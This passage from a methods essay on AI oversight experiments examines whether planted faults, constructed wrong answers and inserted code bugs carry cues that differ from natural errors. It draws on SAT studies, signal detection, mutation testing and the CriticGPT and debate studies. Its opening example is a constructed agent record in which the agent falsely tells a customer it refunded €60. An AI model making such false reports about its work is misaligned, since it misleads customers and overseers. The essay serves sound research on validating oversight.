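| 2 | 14:02:09 | Cancel the order | Success |
| 3 | 14:02:14 | Refund €60 | Success |
| 4 | 14:02:17 | Reply to the customer | "I cancelled the order and refunded €60." |

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) lists several ways to plant a fault in such a record, including removing a successful call together with its result. If the researcher removes step 3 here, the reply becomes false, but the step numbers also jump from 2 to 4 and the footer still counts three calls. Neither inconsistency is what makes the reply wrong. An agent that really forgot the refund would have produced steps 1 to 3 and a footer that counts two calls.

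The four views give the guesser different things to work with:

| What the guesser sees | Gap in step numbers | Wrong count in footer | Can the guesser still find the false claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the request | Visible | Visible | Yes, by comparing the reply with the steps |
| Only steps 2 and 4 | Visible | Hidden | Partly, since the refund could have come earlier |
| The whole record with actions and all numbers masked | Hidden | Hidden | Yes, if each action keeps the same placeholder |
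| Only step numbers and times | Visible | Hidden | No |

Masking is the worst choice for this record because it hides both cues and may leave enough information to do the task. The view with step numbers and times gives the result that is easiest to interpret, but it doesn't show the error in the footer. A fifth view with the step numbers and the footer would show both cues while hiding what the agent did.

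Renumbering the steps and correcting the footer would fix both problems, but the altered record would still have an unusual eight-second pause before the reply and one step fewer than most genuine records. Restoring the missing step would undo the fault. The researcher could instead delete a harmless step, such as a repeated lookup, from some of the genuine records, so that a short record or a long pause no longer implies a false claim.

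### Planted faults in real agent records

In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in records from agents that had successfully fixed software bugs. Each step that touches a file links to the most recent earlier step that touched it. The researchers planted each fault by either deleting one link or redirecting it to an older step, as though the agent had relied on an outdated version of the file.

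They then applied a rule that looks only for a link that is missing or doesn't lead to the latest step. It found the fault in all 188 altered records and flagged none of the 188 originals. The rule needs no information about the agent's task. The originals draw every link the same way, so a genuine mistake by an agent would presumably not produce this fault.

Ordering can also be a cue. In another part of the benchmark, the overseer sees a list of the tools an agent has permission to use and must flag the ones the agent doesn't need. One source of these lists always put the needed tool first. A rule that flagged every tool after the first found all 510 unnecessary tools in that source without an error, although it did poorly on other sources.

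For a second set of planted faults, Zhao and colleagues replaced a value in the record, such as an identifier, with a real value from another record. They rebuilt the links from the altered text, which removed the earlier mark. Six checks for traces of editing, based on features such as the value's format and position, then scored close to chance on 614 pairs.

Zhao and colleagues still don't claim that these records are free of cues. They planted obvious cues to test whether their six checks could detect them, and have so far shown that three can. The other three include the check that came closest to its failure threshold, so it may have scored near chance because the check is weak rather than because the records are free of cues.

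## Human trials that ask people to spot constructed answers without doing the task

When an experiment's overseers are people, the most direct way to check for cues is to have similar people try to pick out the constructed answers without the information needed to do the task. People cost more than classifiers and miss some patterns that classifiers find, but human overseers would probably miss those patterns too.

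Psychologists ran similar trials on reading tests decades ago. The wrong options on those tests are also constructed, since a test writer invents them.

### Reading questions without the passage

The SAT, an American college entrance test, includes multiple-choice questions about short passages. In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave students the questions and options without the passages. In two experiments, 197 college students scored well above chance. Students with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard in the normal test tended to be hard here too. A follow-up on the revised test, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, had similar results and classed more than 60% of the questions as flawed.

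Unlike in an oversight experiment, the test writers in these trials wrote the right options as well as the wrong ones, so the students had no traces of editing to find. They had to rely on how plausible each option was, what they already knew, and clues in the other questions.

In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) gave questions without passages to verbally able students at eight schools to find out how they answered them. According to Education Week (1994), the 350 students scored above chance but below the 10,000 who had taken the test with its passages. The gap was as large as 21 percentage points on some questions, and would perhaps have been larger with a more typical group of students.

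In a questionnaire afterwards, the students most often said they had chosen answers that were consistent with the other questions, or had worked out the theme of the missing passage from the whole set. These strategies also worked better than the others. Both depend on seeing several questions about the same passage, and *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (Freedle and Kostin, 1996) reports that students guessed better as the number of related questions increased. A trial for an oversight experiment should therefore show each participant only one item from any source, unless the overseers saw several.

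### The reply from Freedle and Kostin

Katz and colleagues concluded that SAT reading scores depend substantially on things other than understanding the passages. In *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?*, Freedle and Kostin (1994) disagreed, arguing that if test-takers ignored the passages, features of the passages would not predict which questions are hard. According to Sorrells and Britton's *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill*, eight features significantly predicted difficulty, and only one of them described the question alone. The other seven described the passage or its overlap with the question, such as words that appear in both. Freedle and Kostin accepted that students can answer many questions without the passage, but thought it unlikely that students ignore the passage when they have it.

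Katz's group replied in *The SAT Reading Task in Question* that the analysis used 46 passage variables and 19 question variables, and assumed that the 19 captured whatever did not depend on the passage. That assumption looks weak because the relative plausibility of the options, which Katz's group considered important, is hard to reduce to a count, and a regression can't estimate the effect of something nobody measured. Word overlap is also ambiguous, since a student who picks the option that shares the most words with the passage is using the passage but not necessarily understanding it.

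Freedle and Kostin later used the same method on 337 listening questions from TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. In *Does the text matter in a multiple choice test of comprehension?*, they report that features of the talks explained at least 33% of the variation in difficulty, while features of the questions alone explained very little. But when each feature was correlated with difficulty separately, seven of the 11 question features showed a significant relationship, as did 36 of the 70 features that involved the talk.

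The two groups were partly answering different questions. Katz and colleagues measured how well students can answer without the passage, while Freedle and Kostin looked for signs of how students use the passage when they have it. According to Sorrells and Britton, Freedle and Kostin thought that checking whether high scorers had a coherent understanding of the text would give better evidence. The equivalent in an oversight experiment is to have overseers explain the error they found.

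### Choosing the participants

The main group in a trial should resemble the overseers. The correlation with verbal SAT scores suggests that people who are good at a task are also good at guessing without the information it requires, so a trial with less able participants could miss cues that the overseers used.

For the same reason, a blind trial should select its participants the way the main experiment selects its judges. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) recruited 30 people to judge debates between AI models and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and how good their explanations were.

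Experts are useful as a second group, but their success is harder to interpret. Like the reader who knows the Ukrainian Civil Code, an expert may reject an answer because it states something false, regardless of the question. If experts do no better than ordinary participants, subject knowledge probably contributes little to the blind score.

A third group could be people who have practised spotting cues, for example by studying labelled answers made by the same method. Their results would suggest what an overseer might learn over a long experiment. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgements, an average of more than 200 for each person they recruited, so their overseers had plenty of time to learn such cues.

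### What participants see and are told

Participants should see the answers in the same layout as the overseers did, with the question or source hidden and the order random. The researcher also has to look for cues outside the text. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates between people and noticed that the debater defending the wrong answer often took longer to write, so their website held back each speech until both were ready.

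Participants need to know that one answer in each pair is wrong on purpose or, if they see answers one at a time, what share of them are. They could then be asked either which answer is right or which one somebody constructed. Asking which one was constructed encourages people to look for signs of editing, so it suits a search for cues. Asking which is right is closer to the overseer's job. A researcher with enough resources could assign half of the participants to each question.

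### Time limits, feedback and payment

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) used a time limit to measure the difficulty of the questions in *QuALITY*, a set of 6,737 four-option questions about stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces). Five people tried each question. They read the question and options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another 5 seconds to answer after it disappeared. A question went into a subset called HARD if most of the five got it wrong but people with unlimited time got it right.

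These readers saw a very small part of the text, so their accuracy of about 50% is not blind accuracy. They earned a bonus of $0.20 per correct answer and averaged $1.03 per ten-question task, or just over five correct answers.

The rushed readers were also an imperfect filter. DeBERTa, trained to answer without seeing the text, scored 43.3% on the full test set and 38.2% on the HARD part, compared with 25% for guessing. Five judgements per question are too few to sort questions reliably. If each rushed reader had a 60% chance of getting a question right, it would still count as HARD 32% of the time because most of the five would get it wrong.

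The natural time limit for a blind trial is the one the overseers have. A shorter limit can help when the hidden information is easy to reconstruct, as with a worked proof. Ten seconds is enough to notice that one proof is longer or oddly phrased, but rarely enough to find an invalid step. However, people would also miss cues that only a careful reader notices, so a trial with the shorter limit can't replace one with the longer limit.

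Feedback lets people learn cues. Michael and colleagues showed their judges the correct answer after every debate because they wanted the judges to improve. Khan and colleagues gave no feedback after the initial training, to reduce learning. A blind trial should give feedback on the same schedule as the experiment. It could also add a final block of items with feedback, since a rise in accuracy during that block would suggest the set contains cues people can learn.

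Paying participants by results encourages them to try. Pang and colleagues combined their bonus with a base payment of $2.25 per task, and hid one question they had written in each task to check effort. In a blind trial, the hidden checks could be pairs with an obvious planted cue, such as a wrong answer three times as long as the right one. If participants miss those, their failure on the other items is little evidence that the constructed answers are hard to spot.

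Letting people abstain complicates the results. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) compares incentives under which judges abstained unless they were 60% sure with incentives that raised this threshold to 75%. At 60%, judges were slightly but not significantly more accurate without the debaters' arguments, and this trend disappeared at 75%. Requiring an answer to every item avoids the problem, and a separate confidence rating can record who was only guessing.

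At the end, participants should say what they relied on, as in the study by Powers and Wilson. Asking earlier would prompt them to look for particular features. People don't always know why they chose an answer, so their replies are best treated as suggestions. If several mention stiff wording, the researcher can define it, count it, and test whether it identifies constructed answers in items that nobody in the trial has seen.

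### Pairs, single answers and d′

In a forced-choice trial, participants see two answers and must say which one is constructed. In a yes/no trial, they see single answers and say whether each is constructed. Some people say "constructed" far more readily than others, which affects their yes/no accuracy even if they are equally good at telling the answers apart.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics developed for such judgements, separates the two. It assumes that each answer gives the participant an impression of how constructed it seems, and that the participant says "constructed" when the impression passes some threshold. Impressions of genuine and constructed answers both follow a bell curve with the same spread. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

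d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of constructed answers that the participant calls constructed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine answers that the participant calls constructed. The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(69%) is about 0.5 and *z*(93%) is about 1.5. Here are three invented participants who each judge a set in which half of the answers are constructed:

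| Participant | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 69% | 31% | 69% | 1.0 |
| Ben | 93% | 69% | 62% | 1.0 |
| Cleo | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0 |

Ana and Ben are equally good at telling the answers apart, but Ben is less accurate because he is more suspicious. Cleo labels 80% of the constructed answers as constructed, but she also gives that label to 80% of the genuine ones, so she shows no ability to tell them apart. If a participant has a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, *z* is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a response to each count and one to each total.

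Forced choice removes any bias toward saying "constructed", because participants must choose exactly one answer from each pair. They may still favour the first or second position, so the order has to be random. Under the same assumptions, accuracy on random pairs is the share of a standard normal curve below d′/√2, which equals the AUC of the participant's impressions. A d′ of 1 gives 76% on pairs, compared with at most 69% on single answers. When the wrong answer is an edited copy of the right one, accuracy on pairs can exceed this formula's prediction, because comparing the two cancels out what they share.

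Clinical trials use a similar measure, Bang's blinding index, to assess patients' guesses about whether they received a drug or a placebo. For each group, it is the share of patients who guess correctly minus the share who guess wrongly, with "don't know" answers counted only in the total. For Cleo's answers, the index would be 0.6 for the constructed ones and −0.6 for the genuine ones. Opposite values like these indicate a habit of guessing the same way for both groups, while two positive values indicate that people can tell the groups apart.

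Only the treatment is hidden from these patients. A patient who correctly guesses "drug" because the symptoms went away has noticed the drug working, much as a participant who finds the error in an answer has done the task. Medical imaging studies can avoid this problem by asking radiologists to tell simulated lesions from real ones. There is a lesion either way, so finding it doesn't show whether it is real. An oversight experiment could similarly mix constructed errors with natural ones, so that every answer is wrong and participants judge only whether the error was constructed.

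### How many judgements a trial needs

Suppose that people can pick out the constructed answer in 60% of pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent judgements must be

*n* = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With single answers, the same sensitivity gives an accuracy of only about 57%, which takes about 390 judgements to detect. Since 194 pairs contain 388 answers, participants would read about the same amount either way.

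Showing that people can't pick out the constructed answers takes more data. No trial can prove that blind accuracy is exactly 50%, so the researcher has to choose a margin, such as 55%, and show that accuracy is below it. If the truth is 50%, an 80% chance of succeeding with a one-sided test at the 5% level requires

*n* = (1.64 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ (0.55 − 0.5)² ≈ 620

The margin has a large effect on the cost. Lowering it to 52% would raise the number to nearly 3,900.

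Both calculations assume that every judgement comes from a different person looking at a different item. In practice, each person judges many items and several people judge each item. If one pair has a blatant cue, the tenth person to spot it adds little information about the rest of the set. Likewise, 20 correct judgements from one sharp-eyed person say less about people in general than 20 from different people. When each person makes *m* judgements and each item receives *k*, the required number is multiplied by roughly

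1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*ₚ + (*k* − 1)*ρ*ᵢ

Here *ρ*ₚ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person and *ρ*ᵢ is the correlation between two judgements of the same item. Suppose that they are 0.05 and 0.2, which means that true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of about 11 points between people and 22 points between items. If each person judges 20 items and each item receives 10 judgements, the multiplier is 1 + 0.95 + 1.8 = 3.75:

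| Aim | Independent judgements | Judgements in this design | People | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect 60% against 50% | 194 | about 730 | 37 | 73 |
| Show that accuracy is below 55% | about 620 | about 2,300 | 116 | 230 |

Using more items with fewer judgements each is more efficient. With one judgement per item, the multiplier falls to 1.95. Adding people can't make up for a shortage of items if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about the construction method and not just the items tested. With 50 items and this much variation between them, the 95% margin of error would stay above 6 points however many people took part.

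### When the result is not significant

A small trial can easily miss a cue. If participants get 34 of 60 independent judgements right, or 57%, the result is not significantly different from chance. But the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 69%, so the result is also compatible with a cue that people use quite often. If the true accuracy were 60%, a trial of this size would miss the difference from chance about seven times in ten. Reporting the interval shows readers this uncertainty, which the statement "participants could not tell the answers apart" leaves out.

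Constructed answers can contain cues even when average accuracy in a large trial is 50%. Suppose that constructed answers are longer than right ones in maths questions and shorter in history questions. Participants who always reject the longer answer will be right on maths and wrong on history, and their scores will average out to chance. An overseer who gets feedback could learn to reject the longer answer in maths and the shorter one in history. Plotting accuracy for each question would show two clusters.

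The average can also hide a single skilled participant. Someone who guesses on 20 pairs has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting at least 18 right, so one such score among 40 people is worth investigating. That person's answer to the closing question about what they relied on may be the most useful in the trial.

### Judges who have not read the story

The debate experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues contain something close to a blind trial. Both used questions about science-fiction stories from the HARD part of QuALITY. Judges saw a question with the right answer and a tempting wrong one, but not the story. Two debaters who could read the story then argued for opposing answers, quoting from it.

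Before reading any arguments, judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues stated how likely they thought each answer was. Their probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%. Michael and colleagues take this as support for their view that judges can almost never guess the answer from prior knowledge.

If the stated probabilities were well calibrated, the judges' blind accuracy could be at most about 57% (0.91 × 55% + 0.06 × 65% + 0.03 × 100%). But people who say "50–50" can still do better than chance when they have to choose. The judges also had little reason to think hard about their first estimate, because they were scored on their final one. Making them choose an answer at the start would have been a better test.

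Khan and colleagues measured accuracy without the debate and called it the naive baseline. People scored 60% and language models 48%, compared with 50% for guessing. Whether 60% is clearly better than guessing depends on the number of judgements. The 95% interval would be 46% to 74% with one judgement on each of the 47 questions in the final test phase, and 53% to 67% with one on each of the 200 questions used with people over the whole study.

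The baseline also puts the main results in a different light:

| Judges | Naive baseline | One adviser, right half the time | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and models, and people were 12 points more accurate than models with or without it. A single adviser raised people's accuracy by 18 points and models' by 6, so people seem to benefit more than models from this help. These comparisons are rough because people and models did not answer exactly the same questions.

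The naive baseline is a useful blind test for cues because it has the right participants and format and withholds the story that a judge would need. But if participants beat chance, it can't show whether they noticed a cue or chose the answer that was more plausible given the question. Showing a second group the two answers without the question would help, because if they also beat chance, the reason could not be how well an answer fits the question.

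## Comparing constructed wrong answers with naturally occurring errors

A blind test usually compares constructed wrong answers with right ones. Even if a guesser can tell them apart, the experimenter still doesn't know whether models' own mistakes differ from right answers in the same way. Suppose the constructed wrong answers are longer than the right ones. If natural errors are longer by about the same amount, an overseer who distrusts long answers will do as well on real mistakes as in the experiment. The overseer's score then overstates how many errors they find by checking the work, but it fairly predicts how often they will be right in practice. If natural errors are the same length as right answers, distrusting long answers won't help outside the experiment, and the score will overestimate how often the overseer will be right.

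### Three sets of answers

To find out which case applies, the experimenter needs three sets: right answers, constructed wrong answers and natural errors. A blind guesser then tries to tell each set from each of the others, which gives three AUCs:

| Right vs constructed | Right vs natural | Constructed vs natural | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Chance | High | Construction left a cue that natural errors lack, so the score may be too high a forecast |
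| High | High | Chance | The feature marks errors of both kinds, so its benefit carries over to real mistakes |
| Chance | High | High | Natural errors have a giveaway that the constructed ones lack, so the score may be too low a forecast |
| High | High | High | Both kinds differ from right answers, but in different ways or to different degrees |
| Chance | Chance | Chance | This guesser found no cue |

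If constructed and natural errors both look exactly like right answers, they also look exactly like each other. If the guesser scores high only when telling the two kinds of error apart, this therefore suggests that it was too weak, or the sets too small, to tell errors from right answers.

An example helps to explain the fourth row. Suppose that right answers average 100 words, natural errors 110 and constructed errors 120, and that lengths in each set are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20. Length then has an AUC of 0.76 for telling constructed errors from right answers, and 0.64 for telling natural errors from either. An overseer who rejects every answer over 110 words catches 69% of the constructed errors and 50% of the natural ones, and wrongly rejects 31% of the right answers. If half of the answers are wrong, this overseer's accuracy is 69% in the experiment, where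 the errors are constructed, and about 60% on natural errors, so only part of the benefit of using length carries over.

All three AUCs would also be high if the constructed errors were longer and the natural ones contained more hedging. To distinguish this case from the length example, the experimenter can train a classifier on right and constructed answers, then test it on right answers and natural errors. In the length example, a classifier that relies on length would still have an AUC of 0.64. If the natural errors differed from right answers only in hedging, its AUC would be about 0.5.

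The constructed and natural errors have to match in other respects, or the guesser may succeed by recognising the topic. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, for instance, the planted and natural failures came largely from different types of task. One remedy is to have a model answer each question several times, keep the questions with both right and wrong answers, and make the constructed errors by editing some of the right answers. With five attempts per question, this keeps about 83% of the questions that the model gets right 70% of the time, but only about 10% of those it gets right 98% of the time, so the results would apply mainly to questions of moderate difficulty.

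Constructed and natural wrong answers to the same questions can still contain different types of error. For example, the prompt that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used for maths problems ruled out arithmetic slips, which models do make. A guesser might use these slips to tell natural errors from constructed ones. The slips aren't a cue, because they are part of what makes the answers wrong, but the difference still matters for the forecast, since an overseer may be better at finding one type of error than another. Comparing constructed and natural errors of the same type would help to separate the effect of error type from the effect of cues.

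### Mutants and real faults in software

Software researchers have been making this comparison for much longer. They often assess a test suite, a collection of automatic checks on a program, by counting how many artificial faults it detects. These faults, called mutants, are tiny changes such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. The test suite corresponds to the overseer in an AI oversight experiment.

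Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, asked whether a test suite that detects more mutants also detects more real faults. They searched the histories of five Java programs for bug fixes and removed unrelated changes by hand, which left 357 pairs of program versions that differ only in the fix. They then made about 230,000 mutants from the fixed versions. For each real fault, there is therefore a correct program, the same program with a natural error, and the same program with a constructed error.

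Test suites that detected more mutants were also more likely to detect real faults. This correlation held after controlling for how much of the code each suite runs, and it was stronger than the correlation between that coverage and real fault detection. For 73% of the real faults, tests that exposed the fault also tended to expose mutants. For another 10%, this would have required new or stronger kinds of mutant, and Just and colleagues count the remaining 17% as a limit of the method.

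This suggests that oversight experiments using constructed errors could rank overseers in roughly the right order even if those errors are easier or harder to catch than natural ones. The ranking might still be wrong for types of error that nobody knows how to construct.

Who makes the errors may also matter. Andrews (2005) reports that mutants were similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. A person who plants a fault knows that somebody will look for it, and may try to hide it.

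### Inserted and detected bugs in the CriticGPT study

OpenAI found a similar difference between bugs that people had inserted into code written by ChatGPT and bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques code to help human reviewers, and tested it on known bugs of both kinds.

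The inserted bugs came from paid contractors who reported a median of five years' experience in Python. Each contractor edited code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had found it in a review. In one example, the original function makes several separate empty lists. The edited version makes several references to a single list, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them.

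Contractors could run an AI critic on the edited code, and were asked to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule is lenient. If the critic catches a bug with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the bug passes with probability

1 − *p*³

A bug that the critic catches 80% of the time would still satisfy the rule 49% of the time. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce the rule strictly, but they found it made the bugs noticeably harder for both themselves and the critics to catch.

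The detected bugs are naturally occurring errors from ordinary ChatGPT training data. A human rater had given the code a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

| | Inserted bugs | Detected bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A contractor's edit | ChatGPT's own mistake |
| Human critiques rated comprehensive | Less often | More often |
| Severity of the bugs that reviewers caught | Higher | Lower |
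| CriticGPT's critique preferred to a human's | More than 80% of the time | 63% of the time |

The inserted bugs were therefore more serious than the natural ones and harder for people to catch. In *RTLReviewBench*, by contrast, AI reviewers missed fewer planted bugs than natural ones, so constructed errors can be either harder or easier to catch.

The comparison of human critiques measures comprehensiveness, which is not quite the same as a catch rate. A critique is comprehensive if it leaves out no clear and severe problem. An edited program contains the contractor's bug and any mistakes that ChatGPT had already made, so a reviewer may have more to find.

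CriticGPT's advantage over people was also much smaller on detected bugs. People did better on that set, which would narrow the gap by itself. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on inserted bugs. In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues report that one version improved on ChatGPT by more on inserted bugs than on detected ones. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

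Training on inserted bugs still helped, since critics trained only on unedited code did much worse on both sets in an automatic evaluation by GPT-4. Skill at finding constructed errors evidently carried over in part to natural ones, but testing on the inserted set alone would have exaggerated the improvement.

McAleese and colleagues list the difference between inserted bugs and natural errors as a key limitation, and suggest training models to insert the bugs in place of contractors. Later benchmarks such as *Tampered ML* use models to insert errors, but they prompt the models rather than train them. These errors may be closer to a model's usual output, but they may also have stylistic patterns that a contractor's edits would lack.

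### Did the classifiers find cues or bugs?

The CriticGPT study also tested whether the inserted bugs were too easy to detect. McAleese and colleagues trained language models of different sizes, called discriminators, to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly, and accuracy rose smoothly with model size.

The small models' failure suggests that there were no simple cues, such as a phrase that contractors often added. The larger models' success is hard to interpret because this was not a blind test. The discriminators saw the code, so they could have found the bugs or noticed subtle traces of editing, and larger models should be better at both. McAleese and colleagues also added a large amount of other good and bad code to the training data, which would have encouraged the models to look for bugs.

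In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The discriminator had missed bugs that another model could find and describe, which suggests that it was not simply good at finding bugs. This result doesn't show how it succeeded in the other cases.

Natural errors would help settle the question. If the discriminator flags code with ChatGPT's own bugs about as often as code with inserted ones, it is probably finding bugs. If it flags only the inserted ones, it may be using traces of editing or may detect only the types of bug that contractors tend to insert. Testing it on harmless edits by the same contractors would separate these two explanations, because such edits leave traces but add no bug.

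A very high score could also be evidence of cues, because the discriminator had to predict tampering and some untampered code contains natural bugs. Suppose one untampered program in five has a bug. A perfect bug-finder would flag every tampered program and 20% of the untampered ones, so its accuracy would be 90% on a set with equal numbers of each. A discriminator that scored 97% would have to be using something other than the presence of a bug.

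Length is one possible cue. In CriticGPT's training data, tampered answers averaged 396 tokens and unmodified ones 313. But the questions paired with tampered answers were also longer, at 110 tokens compared with 92, and the contractors didn't edit the questions. At least part of the difference in answer length therefore probably comes from which tasks the contractors worked on. Comparing each answer before and after the edit would avoid this problem.

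Bug detectors trained on artificial bugs can do very badly on real code. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) describes detectors that had over 90% accuracy on artificial bugs, but fewer than 10% of their warnings on real software were correct. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between artificial and real bugs, and reports much better results from training detectors first on artificial bugs and then on real ones.

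Accuracy and precision are different measures, however, and some of the gap could come from how rare real bugs are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bugs and wrongly flags 10% of correct code. On a set where half of the programs have a bug, its accuracy and precision are both 90%. If only one program in a hundred has a bug, it will correctly flag an average of 0.9 programs per hundred and wrongly flag 9.9, so its precision falls to about 8% even though the bugs are the same. A comparison of constructed and natural errors should therefore report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, or use AUC, because these measures don't depend on how common errors are.

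### Natural errors that nobody caught

The detected bugs in the CriticGPT study were natural but not typical of all natural bugs, because McAleese and colleagues knew about them only after a person had noticed them. The real faults that Just and colleagues studied were not typical either. The researchers began with 1,179 possible fixes and kept only faults that an existing test could expose.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each of the 50 easy ones and a 20% chance of catching each of the 50 hard ones. One reviewer finds about 40 easy errors and 10 hard ones, and these 50 become the experiment's set of natural errors. An equally skilled overseer would catch 68% of the errors in that set but only 50% of all 100. If the same overseer caught 60% of some constructed errors, these would look harder than natural errors when they are actually easier.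 We can therefore conclude from the CriticGPT study only that inserted bugs are harder to catch than natural bugs that somebody had already caught, not that they are harder than natural bugs in general.

A second reviewer helps to estimate how many errors have not been found. A method that ecologists use to count animals estimates the total by multiplying the numbers that each reviewer found and dividing by the number that both found. In the example, each reviewer finds 50 errors and 34 of these are the same, so the estimate is 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74, while the true number is 100. The method assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, so it underestimates the total when both reviewers tend to miss the same hard ones.

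In another part of the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues looked for errors that people had missed by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a human rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, they showed the answer and the critique to a contractor, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without a critique rated them that low only 6% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed to find a problem. Still, the human raters had evidently missed some natural errors.

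Answer keys and automatic tests can identify errors without anyone noticing them. In a further experiment, McAleese and colleagues had ChatGPT attempt difficult programming problems many times and used a test suite to find which attempts worked. Contractors saw one working and one failing solution and had 20 minutes to choose the working one without running the code. They became less accurate as the problems got harder, and critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not help significantly.

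This differs sharply from the results on inserted bugs, where AI critics caught far more than people did. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because ChatGPT had many attempts at each solution, while the critic wrote only one critique. The hardest natural errors gave the least encouraging result, and a study limited to inserted and previously detected bugs would have missed it.

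Another way to avoid the selection problem is to have experts mark every step of every answer. Mathematicians did this for the proofs in *Hard2Verify*, so the errors they recorded include ones that a casual reader would not notice. Experts miss errors too, but probably fewer than an ordinary overseer does.

### Longer answers are more often wrong

Naturally occurring wrong answers can be longer than right ones, and construction can exaggerate this difference. In HaluEval QA, the false answers that ChatGPT wrote on request average nearly five times as many words as the right ones. *The Illusion of Progress* studies naturally occurring errors from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which answered more than 11,000 questions from three public datasets. Their wrong answers also tended to be longer than their right ones, and to vary more in length.

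Answer length alone had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.69 for Llama and 0.66 to 0.73 for Mistral. Averaging the length of ten answers to the same question worked slightly better. For Mistral, this average had a mean AUC of 0.713, nearly as high as the 0.732 for semantic entropy, a more complicated method that measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies.

The paper suggests two reasons why wrong answers are longer. A model inventing an answer may add detail to make it coherent, and an early mistake can lead to others that lengthen the answer. Refusals could also account for part of the difference, because the study counted them as wrong, and a sentence explaining that the model doesn't know is longer than the name or date a question calls for. GPT-4o mini graded the answers, which adds some mistakes in the labels.

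Even so, construction may not explain every difference in length. If these results apply to the model under oversight, an overseer who distrusts long answers also has an advantage on real mistakes, though a far smaller one than on HaluEval QA. An experimenter can measure this by comparing the AUC of length on natural and constructed errors from the same questions.

This complicates the usual advice to make right and wrong answers equally long. Equal lengths are best for measuring how well overseers find errors by checking the work. But if the experiment is meant to forecast their accuracy on natural errors, equal lengths remove a clue that overseers would have in practice. The forecast would be better if constructed wrong answers were longer than right ones by as much as natural wrong answers are, provided that the measured difference in length doesn't come from refusals.

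### Human bugs and AI bugs in the same program

*Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) is a newer collection of faulty code that mixes both kinds of error. The researchers started with 3,043 programs that people had written for programming contests and that contained natural bugs, along with 1,361 corrected programs. They asked GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, to insert one bug into each program. The collection contains 11,851 faulty programs, each with a human bug, an AI bug or both.

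The collection is presented as a comparison of human and AI errors, but the errors also differ in intent, because the people were trying to write working programs while the models were following instructions to break them. Granger and colleagues acknowledge that natural AI bugs would be more realistic, but say that collecting them at scale isn't feasible because it is hard to establish who wrote a piece of code. If a classifier learned to tell the two groups apart, we wouldn't know whether it had recognised AI mistakes or deliberate ones. Adding bugs that models made while trying to solve the same contest problems would let us distinguish these explanations.

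Some of the inserted bugs may also be harmless, which would make their labels wrong. An automatic check confirmed that the altered programs were valid code, but not that the new bug made them fail.

In a small trial on 135 difficult programs, a model repaired programs with only one of two kinds of bug more often than programs with both. Granger and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the bugs interact. But two bugs would be harder to repair than one even without interaction. If a model fixes each bug 60% of the time, independently, it will fix both only 36% of the time.

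Oversight experiments can easily mix inserted and natural bugs in the same program by accident. A contractor may insert a bug into ChatGPT's code that already has a natural one. An overseer who rejects the program because of the natural bug then gets credit for catching the inserted one, unless the experimenter checks the reason for the rejection. Starting from code that has passed a thorough test suite reduces this risk.

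### Inserted and real errors in scientific papers

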